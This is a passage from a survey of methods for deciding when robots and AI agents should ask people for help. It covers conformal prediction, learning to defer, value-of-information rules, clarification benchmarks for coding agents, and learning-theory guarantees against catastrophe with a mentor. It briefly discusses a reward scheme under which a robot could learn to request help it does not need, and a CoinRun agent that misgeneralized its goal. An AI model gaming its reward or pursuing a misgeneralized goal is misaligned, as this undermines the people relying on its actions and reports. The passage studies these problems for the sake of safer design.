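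People can also show a robot what matters. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only the object can explain the change. It also describes an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which a person demonstrates a few movements that start above a laptop and lead away from it. A neural network then learns a feature that is new to the robot.

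*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes that a robot can also work out which feature to ask about. The robot learns from demonstrations and looks for features that vary widely between them. If people carry a cup past a laptop at many different distances, they may not care about the distance, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot says it is unsure about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that take the laptop into account.

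In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot's own attempt. These differences are small. The experimenters also made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the value of a good question rather than the robot's ability to find one. The robot has to choose from a list of known features, so it could not ask about cars waiting behind unless they were already on the list.

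## Rules for deciding when to ask

Even a system that describes its situation well needs a rule for using that description to decide when to ask for help. The competence-aware system uses a full planning model to make this decision. Many robots and software agents use a simpler rule to decide at each step whether to continue or get help.

| Rule | What it needs | When the system asks | How it tends to fail |
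|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | A measurement and a limit | The measurement crosses the limit | It reacts to harmless pauses and misses trouble that looks normal |
| Uncertainty threshold | A probability for each option | More than one option is still plausible | It goes ahead when the system is confidently wrong |
| Comparison of errors | The chance of error for the machine and for the person | The person is less likely to be wrong, by enough to cover the cost of asking | It relies on an old or narrow record of the person |
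| Estimate of benefit | The expected outcome with and without help | Help would improve the outcome by more than it costs | It overestimates what help adds |

### Fixed triggers

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a fixed trigger. A robot exploring unfamiliar ground alerts its operator if it has moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds, or if the area it has explored has not grown for 10 seconds. The second condition catches a robot that keeps moving over ground it has already covered.

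Such a rule takes little computation, and an operator can predict when it will produce an alert. But it doesn't distinguish between reasons for stopping, so a robot waiting for dust to settle sets off the same alert as one wedged against a rock. A robot driving down a slope it cannot climb back up sets off no alert, because it is moving and seeing new ground. Raising the limit from 12 seconds to 30 would prevent some needless alerts, but it would also leave a wedged robot stuck for longer.

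### Uncertainty thresholds and conformal prediction

A system that assigns probabilities to its options can ask for help whenever the probability of its best option is below, say, 80%. This works badly if the probabilities don't match how often the system is right. For example, a language model that reports 80% confidence may be right only 60% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, avoids this problem by setting the threshold from past cases with known answers.

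*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model writes several possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. KnowNo then drops the unlikely options. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

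The designers set the cut-off in advance:

1. They collect N calibration cases and label the right option in each.
2. They give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right option was unlikely.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate they are willing to accept. Call this score q.
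4. In each new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, the designers use the 18th smallest score as the threshold, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose a new request gives four options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The robot keeps the first two, so it asks. If the probabilities were 0.8, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, it would keep only the first and act without asking.

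This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions when all the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. The robot drops the right option only if the new score is larger than the 18th smallest old one, which puts it in position 19 or 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Inaccurate probabilities make the system ask more questions, because the cut-off has to be so low that several options nearly always pass.

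The 90% is an average, so it can conceal poor performance on hard requests. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and the robot gets 97.5% of them right, but it gets only 60% of the hard ones right. Its overall success rate is still 90%, even if the hard requests are the ones that involve metal and microwaves. The figure is also an average over the different sets of calibration cases the designers might have collected. With only 19 cases, there is about a one-in-12 chance that the cut-off keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the cut-off until they could be 99% sure of reaching the target.

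Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment because the robot's action at one step changes the situation at the next. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one case and uses the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. If the correct steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the sequence is assigned 0.4.

KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. They also proved that it minimizes the average number of options offered to the person, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate. Minimizing this average doesn't necessarily minimize the number of questions. If one request leaves one option and another leaves three, the average is two and the person gets one question. If both requests leave two options, the average is still two, but the person gets two questions.

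The guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is on the list, and that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The second assumption is demanding in an open world. Suppose the designers calibrate a robot in one kitchen and a family uses it in another, where the crockery is unfamiliar and the model scores the right option below 0.3 in four requests out of ten. With the cut-off still at 0.3, the robot keeps the right option only 60% of the time, and the method doesn't warn anyone that the guarantee has failed.

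In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a partial remedy called adaptive conformal inference. The system lowers its cut-off each time it left out the right option, and raises it slightly each time it included that option. In the long run, the failure rate settles near the target even if conditions change. But the system has to find out afterwards which option was right, and it has to make mistakes before it adapts.

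Some newer rules for software agents depend on what the agent is uncertain about. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates doubt about what the user wants from doubt about whether the next action is correct, which a single confidence score would combine. The agent rates the first kind before it chooses an action, and asks the user if the rating reaches a threshold. For example, it should ask if it knows how to delete a folder but not which folder the user meant. If it is unsure whether a database search will find a record, it can run the search, since the user could not tell it much.

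None of these rules helps when the system is confidently wrong. If the model gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.95, the system puts it in the microwave without asking.

### Comparing the machine's errors with the person's

An uncertainty threshold also ignores whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate both error rates for each case. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel gave the approach its name in 2018, and much of the later research concerns classification tasks such as reading medical scans. The system asks when

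m(x) > r(x) + c

where m(x) is the chance that the machine is wrong in case x, r(x) is the chance that the person is wrong, and c is the cost of asking, measured as a share of the cost of an error. This is the basic ask-or-act rule with error rates that vary from case to case.

Suppose a robot sorts parcels by reading their labels and can ask a clerk for help by sending a picture. Asking is 2% as bad as making an error. The table compares this rule with one that has the robot ask whenever its chance of error is above 20%.

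| Label | Machine wrong | Clerk wrong | Uncertainty threshold | Comparison of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 1% | 1% | Act | Act |
| Handwritten | 10% | 1% | Act | Ask |
| Soaked by rain | 30% | 35% | Ask | Act |

With this threshold, the system sends the clerk labels that nobody can read and processes the handwritten ones itself, although the clerk would have prevented most of the mistakes on those.

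To learn the rule, the system needs past cases that include both the right answer and the person's answer. A common design gives the system one extra output, "defer". Training penalises the system for its own mistakes and for deferring when the person was wrong. Because the system learns to classify and to defer at the same time, it can concentrate on the cases the person finds hard rather than on those it will hand over anyway.

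The weak point is the record of the person's accuracy. Skilled people rarely make errors, so measuring their error rate takes many answers. The record also narrows once the system is in use, because the clerk sees only the labels that the machine sends. Because the machine no longer sends wet labels, it cannot detect whether the clerk has become better at reading them or a new clerk reads them differently.

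The approach also suits labeling tasks better than robot missions. A label has a right answer, and the decision ends once someone has read it. But a robot stuck in a tunnel may have several good ways out, and the value of help depends on how the rest of the mission goes.

### Estimating whether help would improve the outcome

Jiang and colleagues trained a robot to ask for help when that help was likely to get it moving again. The operator supervises remotely and helps by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. The training data came from 134 episodes in simulated tunnels with narrow passages, dead ends and uneven ground.

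The robot's neural network takes in its recent movement, the area explored, the time since the last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. It makes two estimates on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Autonomous progress** is how well the robot is likely to do alone. The network learned this from stretches in which the robot was not following a waypoint.
- **Human helpfulness** is how well things are likely to go if a person steps in. The network learned this from how much the explored area grew after earlier interventions.

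These estimates shape what the network learns, but the robot decides whether to send an alert using a separate output, which compares the long-run reward for alerting with that for carrying on. The robot earns 1 point for each step in which it explores new ground and loses 1 for each step in which it doesn't. An alert earns between 6 and 11 points if it leads to a useful intervention and loses 1 if the intervention is useless. When nobody responds to an alert, the robot loses 1 point if it then makes progress by itself and gains 1 if it stays stuck.

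This scheme credits the person with all the progress after an intervention, including any the robot would have made alone, and applies no penalty for the person's time when the help works. In principle, a robot could therefore learn to ask for help it did not need. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by replaying 40 randomly chosen situations with and without help. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0), so the help probably produced most of the progress credited to it.

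They first compared the learned rule with others in 100 simulated runs, using simulated operators based on data from 27 real ones. With novice-like operators, the robot explored 217 square metres under the learned rule and 190 under the fixed trigger. With expert-like operators, it explored 232 and 199. A much simpler rule sent an alert whenever predicted autonomous progress was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2. Under that rule, the robot explored 205 square metres with novices and 219 with experts, which is nearly 60% of the learned rule's improvement over the fixed trigger.

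Twenty people then supervised a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor site. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without alerts, one with the fixed trigger and one with the learned rule. They also had to check the labels of objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed trigger | Learned rule |
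|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that succeeded | None | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Recovery time (seconds) | None | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

An alert counted as successful if the person intervened and the robot then made progress before the next alert. Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session with the fixed trigger, compared with seven and four with the learned rule. The learned rule therefore mainly reduced unsuccessful alerts.

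The differences in trust and recovery time were not statistically significant, and people rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed trigger may have kept people's trust because it matched what they could see, such as a robot that had stopped. The gain in explored area is the firmest result, while the differences in the number and success of alerts only just reached significance (p = 0.042 and 0.048).

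Most of the participants were novices, and the study covered one type of task at one site. It also did not include the simple two-threshold rule, so it leaves open whether the more elaborate training makes a difference with real people.

### The value of a question

A software agent can make a similar estimate for a question before asking it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard quantity from decision theory:

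value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

The first term averages over the answers the user might give. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. Suppose an agent is 97% sure of its answer, one more question would make it certain, and each question deducts 0.05 points. Before that deduction, asking raises the expected score by 0.03 points for the animal, so the agent should guess. For the diagnosis it raises the expected score by 0.3, so the agent should ask. A rule that stops asking at 95% confidence would guess in both cases, and one that stops at 99% would ask in both.

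The calculation also rules out questions whose answers would not change what the agent does. If an agent would book the same flight whether its user prefers an aisle or a window seat, asking about the seat has no value for the booking, no matter how unsure the agent is of the answer.

The next table shows the average scores of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the guessing game. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. Dong and colleagues tried a range of settings for these at each cost and reported the best one.

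| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asking) | −0.96 |

The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of the 20 settings tested, even though the alternatives had the advantage of being tuned after the fact. But it lost when the penalty for asking was high, and its score in the last row of the table is below zero. An agent with accurate estimates would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it would do no worse than one that never asked. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much it would learn from its questions. An agent can easily do this when it roughly estimates the value of several questions and picks the highest, because the highest estimate is often the one with the largest error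 in its favour. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

An agent following this rule looks only one step ahead, as the competence-aware system does when it decides whether to stop exploring. Suppose a cheaper flight would suit the user only if they can travel on Sunday and have no bags to check. If neither answer alone would make the agent switch flights, it asks neither question, even though both answers together might.

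### Needless and missed questions

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents choose their questions on 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. Each agent could ask up to five questions per task. The benchmark lists the questions that each incomplete task calls for, so researchers can count both the necessary questions an agent fails to ask and the unnecessary ones it asks.

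The study compared four methods, each with four language models. In the simplest, the agent decides for itself whether to ask. In the second, from Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a separate agent looks for missing information. The third, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the same request and asks about the points where the programs behave differently.

CONTRA, the fourth method, starts with a broad list of possible questions and two plausible answers to each. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it roughly tests whether the answer would change what the agent does. It writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, at least two of the three programs in each group agree on a result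 and the two groups' results differ. After each reply from the user, CONTRA checks which questions still need asking.

| Method | Questions that were needless | Needed questions that the agent missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 58% | 81% |
| Separate agent looks for gaps | 67% | 76% |
| ClarifyGPT | 83% | 72% |
| CONTRA | 55% | 62% |

The measured share of needless questions is probably too high for every method, because a sensible question counts as needless if it is not on the benchmark's list. Even with this overcounting, the agents mostly erred by not asking. Left to itself, GPT-5.5 asked mostly good questions (59% were on the list), but it failed to ask 85% of the questions it needed to.

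Complete tasks give a cleaner measure of needless asking, because they require no questions. With the same small model, Claude Code asked something on 5% of them and OpenHands, another coding agent, on 32.5%. On the incomplete tasks, Claude Code missed 94% of the needed questions and OpenHands missed 92%. CONTRA also asked on 5% of the complete tasks, but it missed only 79% of the needed questions.

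A missed question is not always harmful, because the agent may guess correctly. CONTRA asked more than twice as many of the needed questions as GPT-5.5 alone, but the share of final programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Either most of the guesses were good enough to pass the tests, or the programs that failed had other problems.

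Edwards and Schuster found a larger benefit on a different benchmark, made from real software issues with important details removed. Their two-part system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, resolved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The same method missed three-quarters of the needed questions in Fang and colleagues' tests, so its success may depend on how much the missing details matter and how easy it is to notice their absence.

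Better-chosen questions can reduce both kinds of mistake. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use software tools that need specific details, such as a date or a destination. The paper's agent calculates how much certainty about each detail would help, then subtracts a penalty for repetitive questions. It covered 7–39% more of what ambiguous tasks required than agents using prompting or simpler measures of uncertainty, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

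Models can also learn when to ask through training. Suri and colleagues used their measure of uncertainty as a training signal for two small models, and the models' accuracy on a test of when to use a tool rose from about 37% to between 63% and 65%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* similarly rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later tool use more reliable.

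### When the answer arrives

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as a task goes on. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point, as if the user had just remembered to mention it. The agents could not ask for it themselves, so the experiment does not test whether an agent would think to ask.

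The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

| When the information arrived | Goal (MCP-Atlas) | Data source (MCP-Atlas) | Goal (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
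| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that did not know its goal had to find out almost immediately. Tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" meant the first or second action. Information about which data to use lost value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can work out some of it by exploring its environment.

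Gulati and colleagues' figures do not support their general conclusion that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. The conclusion does hold for missing data sources on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25 with a very late answer and 0.33 with no answer. But when the goal was missing on SWE-Bench Pro, an answer that came 90% of the way through raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, which is probably why the last column rises and falls.

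An agent should sometimes search before asking, because it may be able to find the answer itself. Wang and colleagues show how the case for asking grows with each failed search. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is somewhere in the user's old records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the records are less likely to contain the answer, so the second search has a 21% chance. If that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. The agent should ask once another search is no longer worth the effort.

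Gulati and colleagues also observed when agents ask on their own. They ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which every task lacked some information and the agent could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through.

GPT-5.2's 52% rate of asking is not enough to support the researchers' view that it asked too much, because every session was missing something. Its lower success rate is better evidence: it completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, although the models differ in many other ways. The researchers also judge that both models asked about goals too late, but they base that standard mainly on the other two benchmarks. On the office tasks, the timing of information about the goal made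 no reliable difference, and the agents usually failed even when told everything at the start.

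## Guarantees when a mistake cannot be undone

The robot in the tunnels learned when to ask for help partly by getting stuck, which only delayed it. A car cannot learn about fatal collisions this way, because no amount of good driving afterwards makes up for one. The convergence theorem for competence-aware systems describes how a system acts after enough feedback, so it does not cover any harm the system does before then. Learning theorists have therefore studied whether a learner can avoid irreparable errors, which they call catastrophes, by asking a person for help, and how often it would have to ask.

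### Why trial and error fails

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example. An agent can choose action A or B. In one possible world, A earns 1 point at every step, while B leads to a trap where the agent never earns anything again. In the other world, the effects of A and B are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it has tried an action, and by then it may be in the trap, so no learning algorithm can do well in both worlds.

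Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can start again after each attempt, as in a computer game, or that it can always find a way back from wherever it ends up. Other work compares the learner with the best that anyone could do from its current situation, so an agent already in a trap counts as performing perfectly.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment with computable probabilities. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, in case something better turns up. They proved that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to do anything that could destroy it. The proof assumes that the environment does not offer near-perfect rewards indefinitely, which would give the agent a reason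 to stop exploring.

### Total risk

Learning theory usually requires a learner's average error per decision to fall towards zero. That is too weak a requirement when one error is enough to end everything. Suppose a system will make T decisions, each with a 1/T chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^T

| Decisions (T) | Total risk at 1/T per decision | Total risk at 1/T² per decision |
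|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 0.01% |

The risk per decision falls towards zero in both columns. But if it is 1/T, the total risk never drops below about 63%, because the extra decisions cancel out the extra safety of each one. If it is 1/T², the total risk is roughly 1/T, which falls towards zero as T grows. A system that will make more decisions therefore has to be much more careful with each one.

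### A learner with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) built a model around this requirement in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input, a list of n numbers describing its situation, such as the distance and speed of an oncoming car. It then either picks an action or asks a mentor. The mentor resembles the human authority in a competence-aware system, but shows the agent what to do instead of approving or refusing its proposal.

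The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes this payoff. Similarly, a driver who overtakes safely on a blind bend doesn't know whether the chance of a crash was 5% or 0.005%. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers, and a long run without accidents does not lead it to take more risks.

The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T rounds. Regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

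regret = Π μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Here μₜ is the payoff in round t, xₜ is the input, π(xₜ) is what the mentor would do, yₜ is what the agent does, and Π is the product over all rounds. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of getting through all the rounds and the agent has a 96% chance, the regret is 0.03.

Plaut and colleagues want the regret to go to zero as T grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. For example, it might ask 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds but only 10,000 times in a million. Either goal is easy by itself, since an agent that always asks has no regret and one that never asks is self-sufficient.

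### Local generalization

An agent that asks less and less often has to apply old answers to new situations. The model allows this through an assumption called local generalization: if the mentor took an action in a similar situation, that action is probably safe now. Formally, for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The left side is the difference in safety, in situation x, between doing what the mentor would do there and copying what the mentor did in x′. Suppose the mentor passed a parked truck when the nearest oncoming car was 200 metres away, and L is 0.0001 per metre. If the oncoming car is now 190 metres away, copying the mentor adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. If it is 100 metres away, copying could add 1 percentage point, so the agent would do better to ask.

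The assumption fails if the risk jumps. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) discuss two spots on an X-ray, measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm, a mentor's decision about the smaller spot could be dangerous for the larger one. They reply that a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know that description or the value of L, only how far the current case is from the nearest earlier one. But this distance has to reflect the jump at 3 mm, so whoever defines it needs some of the medical knowledge that the agent was supposed to get from its mentor.

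The model also assumes that the mentor's decision depends only on what the agent can observe. The delivery robot that cannot detect fog would violate this assumption.

### Why the agent needs more than similarity

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, for any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in that worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though its mentor never would. This holds even if the inputs are random points on a line and the agent knows all of them and L in advance.

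The proof divides the line into sections. In each one, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section, and its risk rises towards the middle as steeply as local generalization allows. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

Suppose there are a million rounds and 20,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 19,000 sections never get a question, and about 950,000 rounds fall in them. The agent can only guess in those rounds, so it is wrong about 475,000 times. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 80,000, so the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is about e^(−5.9), or 0.3%.

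The proof needs the number of sections to be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask in every section. With as many sections as rounds, the mistakes would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of getting through. A suitable number always exists if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

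### When the guarantee is possible

The mentor in this proof follows a policy that becomes more complex as T grows. Real mentors may be more regular, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two standard ways.

The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of situations for which the family has a rule for every possible combination of answers. One example is the family of rules of the form "pass if the gap in traffic is longer than some fixed length". For any one gap, it has a rule that passes and a rule that waits. For two gaps, it has no rule that passes in the shorter one and waits in the longer one, so its VC dimension is 1.

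The Littlestone dimension of a family of policies is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing situations one at a time, even though some policy in the family is always right. A family of 1,000 policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most 9. The gap rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always choose a gap between the longest known to be too short and the shortest known to be long enough.

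The guarantee holds for any inputs if the family has a finite Littlestone dimension. It also holds if the family has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning they cannot concentrate too heavily on a small part of the range. For example, situations that make up 1% of the range might come up at most 10% of the time. Smoothness stops the opponent from always picking the borderline gap.

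The algorithm combines a standard learning method, called Hedge, with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the family, all with equal weight.
2. In a small, random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the answer.
3. It chooses a candidate, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that the candidate proposes.
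4. It looks for the most similar recorded case in which the mentor took that same action.
5. If even that case is too different, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and records the case.
6. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits the harm each one can do. Suppose one number describes each situation, L is 1 and there are a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the agent's regret is about 0.01. It asks for help in about 10% of rounds.

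For a description of length n, the bound on regret is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on questions to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. Both bounds get much worse as n increases. The table shows their values for a million rounds.

| Numbers describing the situation (n) | Bound on regret | Bound on share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% |
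| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten numbers, the system would need 10⁴² times as many rounds to reduce the last bound to a tenth of its value. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent in a more orderly environment might ask for help far less often. But the bounds do not show that a car with hundreds of sensor readings would become self-sufficient in its lifetime.

The regret goes to zero as the planned number of rounds, T, grows. This does not mean that the agent becomes safer during a deployment. The agent uses T to decide how similar a case must be. If n is 1, the agent allows a distance of 0.01 when T is 1,000, and only 0.0001 when T is a million.

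### Actions with lasting effects

In this first model, the theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of inputs, so it misses some mistakes. Suppose an agent turns into a dead end where no action earns anything, while the mentor would have stayed on a road that earns 1 point per round. Once there, the agent can copy the mentor perfectly and still earn nothing. The 2024 paper left this problem open.

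The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues solves this problem by comparing the reward the agent collects on its own path with the reward the mentor would collect on theirs. The environment is a Markov decision process with no restarts and possibly infinitely many states, and some actions may be irreversible. Local generalization now also requires that copying the mentor from a similar state lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state.

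The agent can lose reward by being in worse states than the mentor would be in and by choosing worse actions in those states. If an algorithm guarantees that the added risks of catastrophe sum to at most R in every problem of the earlier kind, its loss of reward here over T rounds is at most (T + 1)R. With a million rounds and an R of 0.01, the agent would lose at most about 10,000 of a possible million points. Since R goes to zero as T grows, so does the average loss per round.

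The bounds on lost reward and on questions are both roughly proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The bound on questions is an improvement, but when n is 10 the system would still need 10²² times as many rounds to reduce the rate of asking to a tenth. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use because it takes a lot of computation and has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. They suggest giving the agent a set of the mentor's past decisions at the start, so that it would not have to ask questions across the whole range of situations.

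### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

An earlier experiment shows how hard the familiarity test can be to build. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right. After they moved the coin, the agent often jumped over it and kept running right, as if its goal were the wall. When the agent asked for help, a second program trained on the new version chose its action.

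Having the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its next action improved the results, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal representation of the game did better, but only about as well as asking at random times. Random asking probably helped because some of the requests came before the agent had gone wrong.

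Trinh and colleagues also trained a program to decide when to ask, using the new version itself, which would not be available for training in a real deployment. Given the screen, the program asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. Given only the agent's internal representation, it asked more often when the coin was not in view. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running to the right had always been enough. A distance based on such a representation would be small even in the new situation, so the agent would go ahead without asking.

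### Bayesian learners that defer to a mentor

An agent can also decide when to ask by keeping a list of hypotheses about how the world works and updating their probabilities as evidence comes in. This Bayesian approach does not require a measure of similarity.

In Kosoy's version, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the advisor choose. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least some minimum probability of taking the best action. The true hypothesis is probably still among the plausible ones, so an action that passes the check is probably safe.

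*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers its most probable models of the world, adding them in order of probability until their total probability reaches a set threshold, β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. The agent asks the mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

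"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not describe that event. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. No evidence can count against this model before the event. If β, the agent's level of pessimism, is high enough, the agent keeps the model in the set it uses to judge the worst case, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

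The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. The chance that it fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the starting probability of the imagined model. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, a β of 95% guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise the probability of models that fit the real world.

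| | Similarity-based learner (Plaut) | Delegating learner (Kosoy) | Pessimistic learner (Cohen and Hutter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must know | A family containing the mentor's policy, and distances between cases | A finite list of hypotheses containing the truth, with finitely many states and actions | Possibly infinite lists containing the true world and the mentor's policy |
| What it assumes about the person | A fixed policy, good or bad | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | A policy on the list |
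| Standard of comparison | The mentor | The best possible policy | The mentor, whom it may surpass |
| Guarantee | Bounds for any number of rounds | Bounds that depend on how far ahead the agent looks | Results in the limit for reward and asking |

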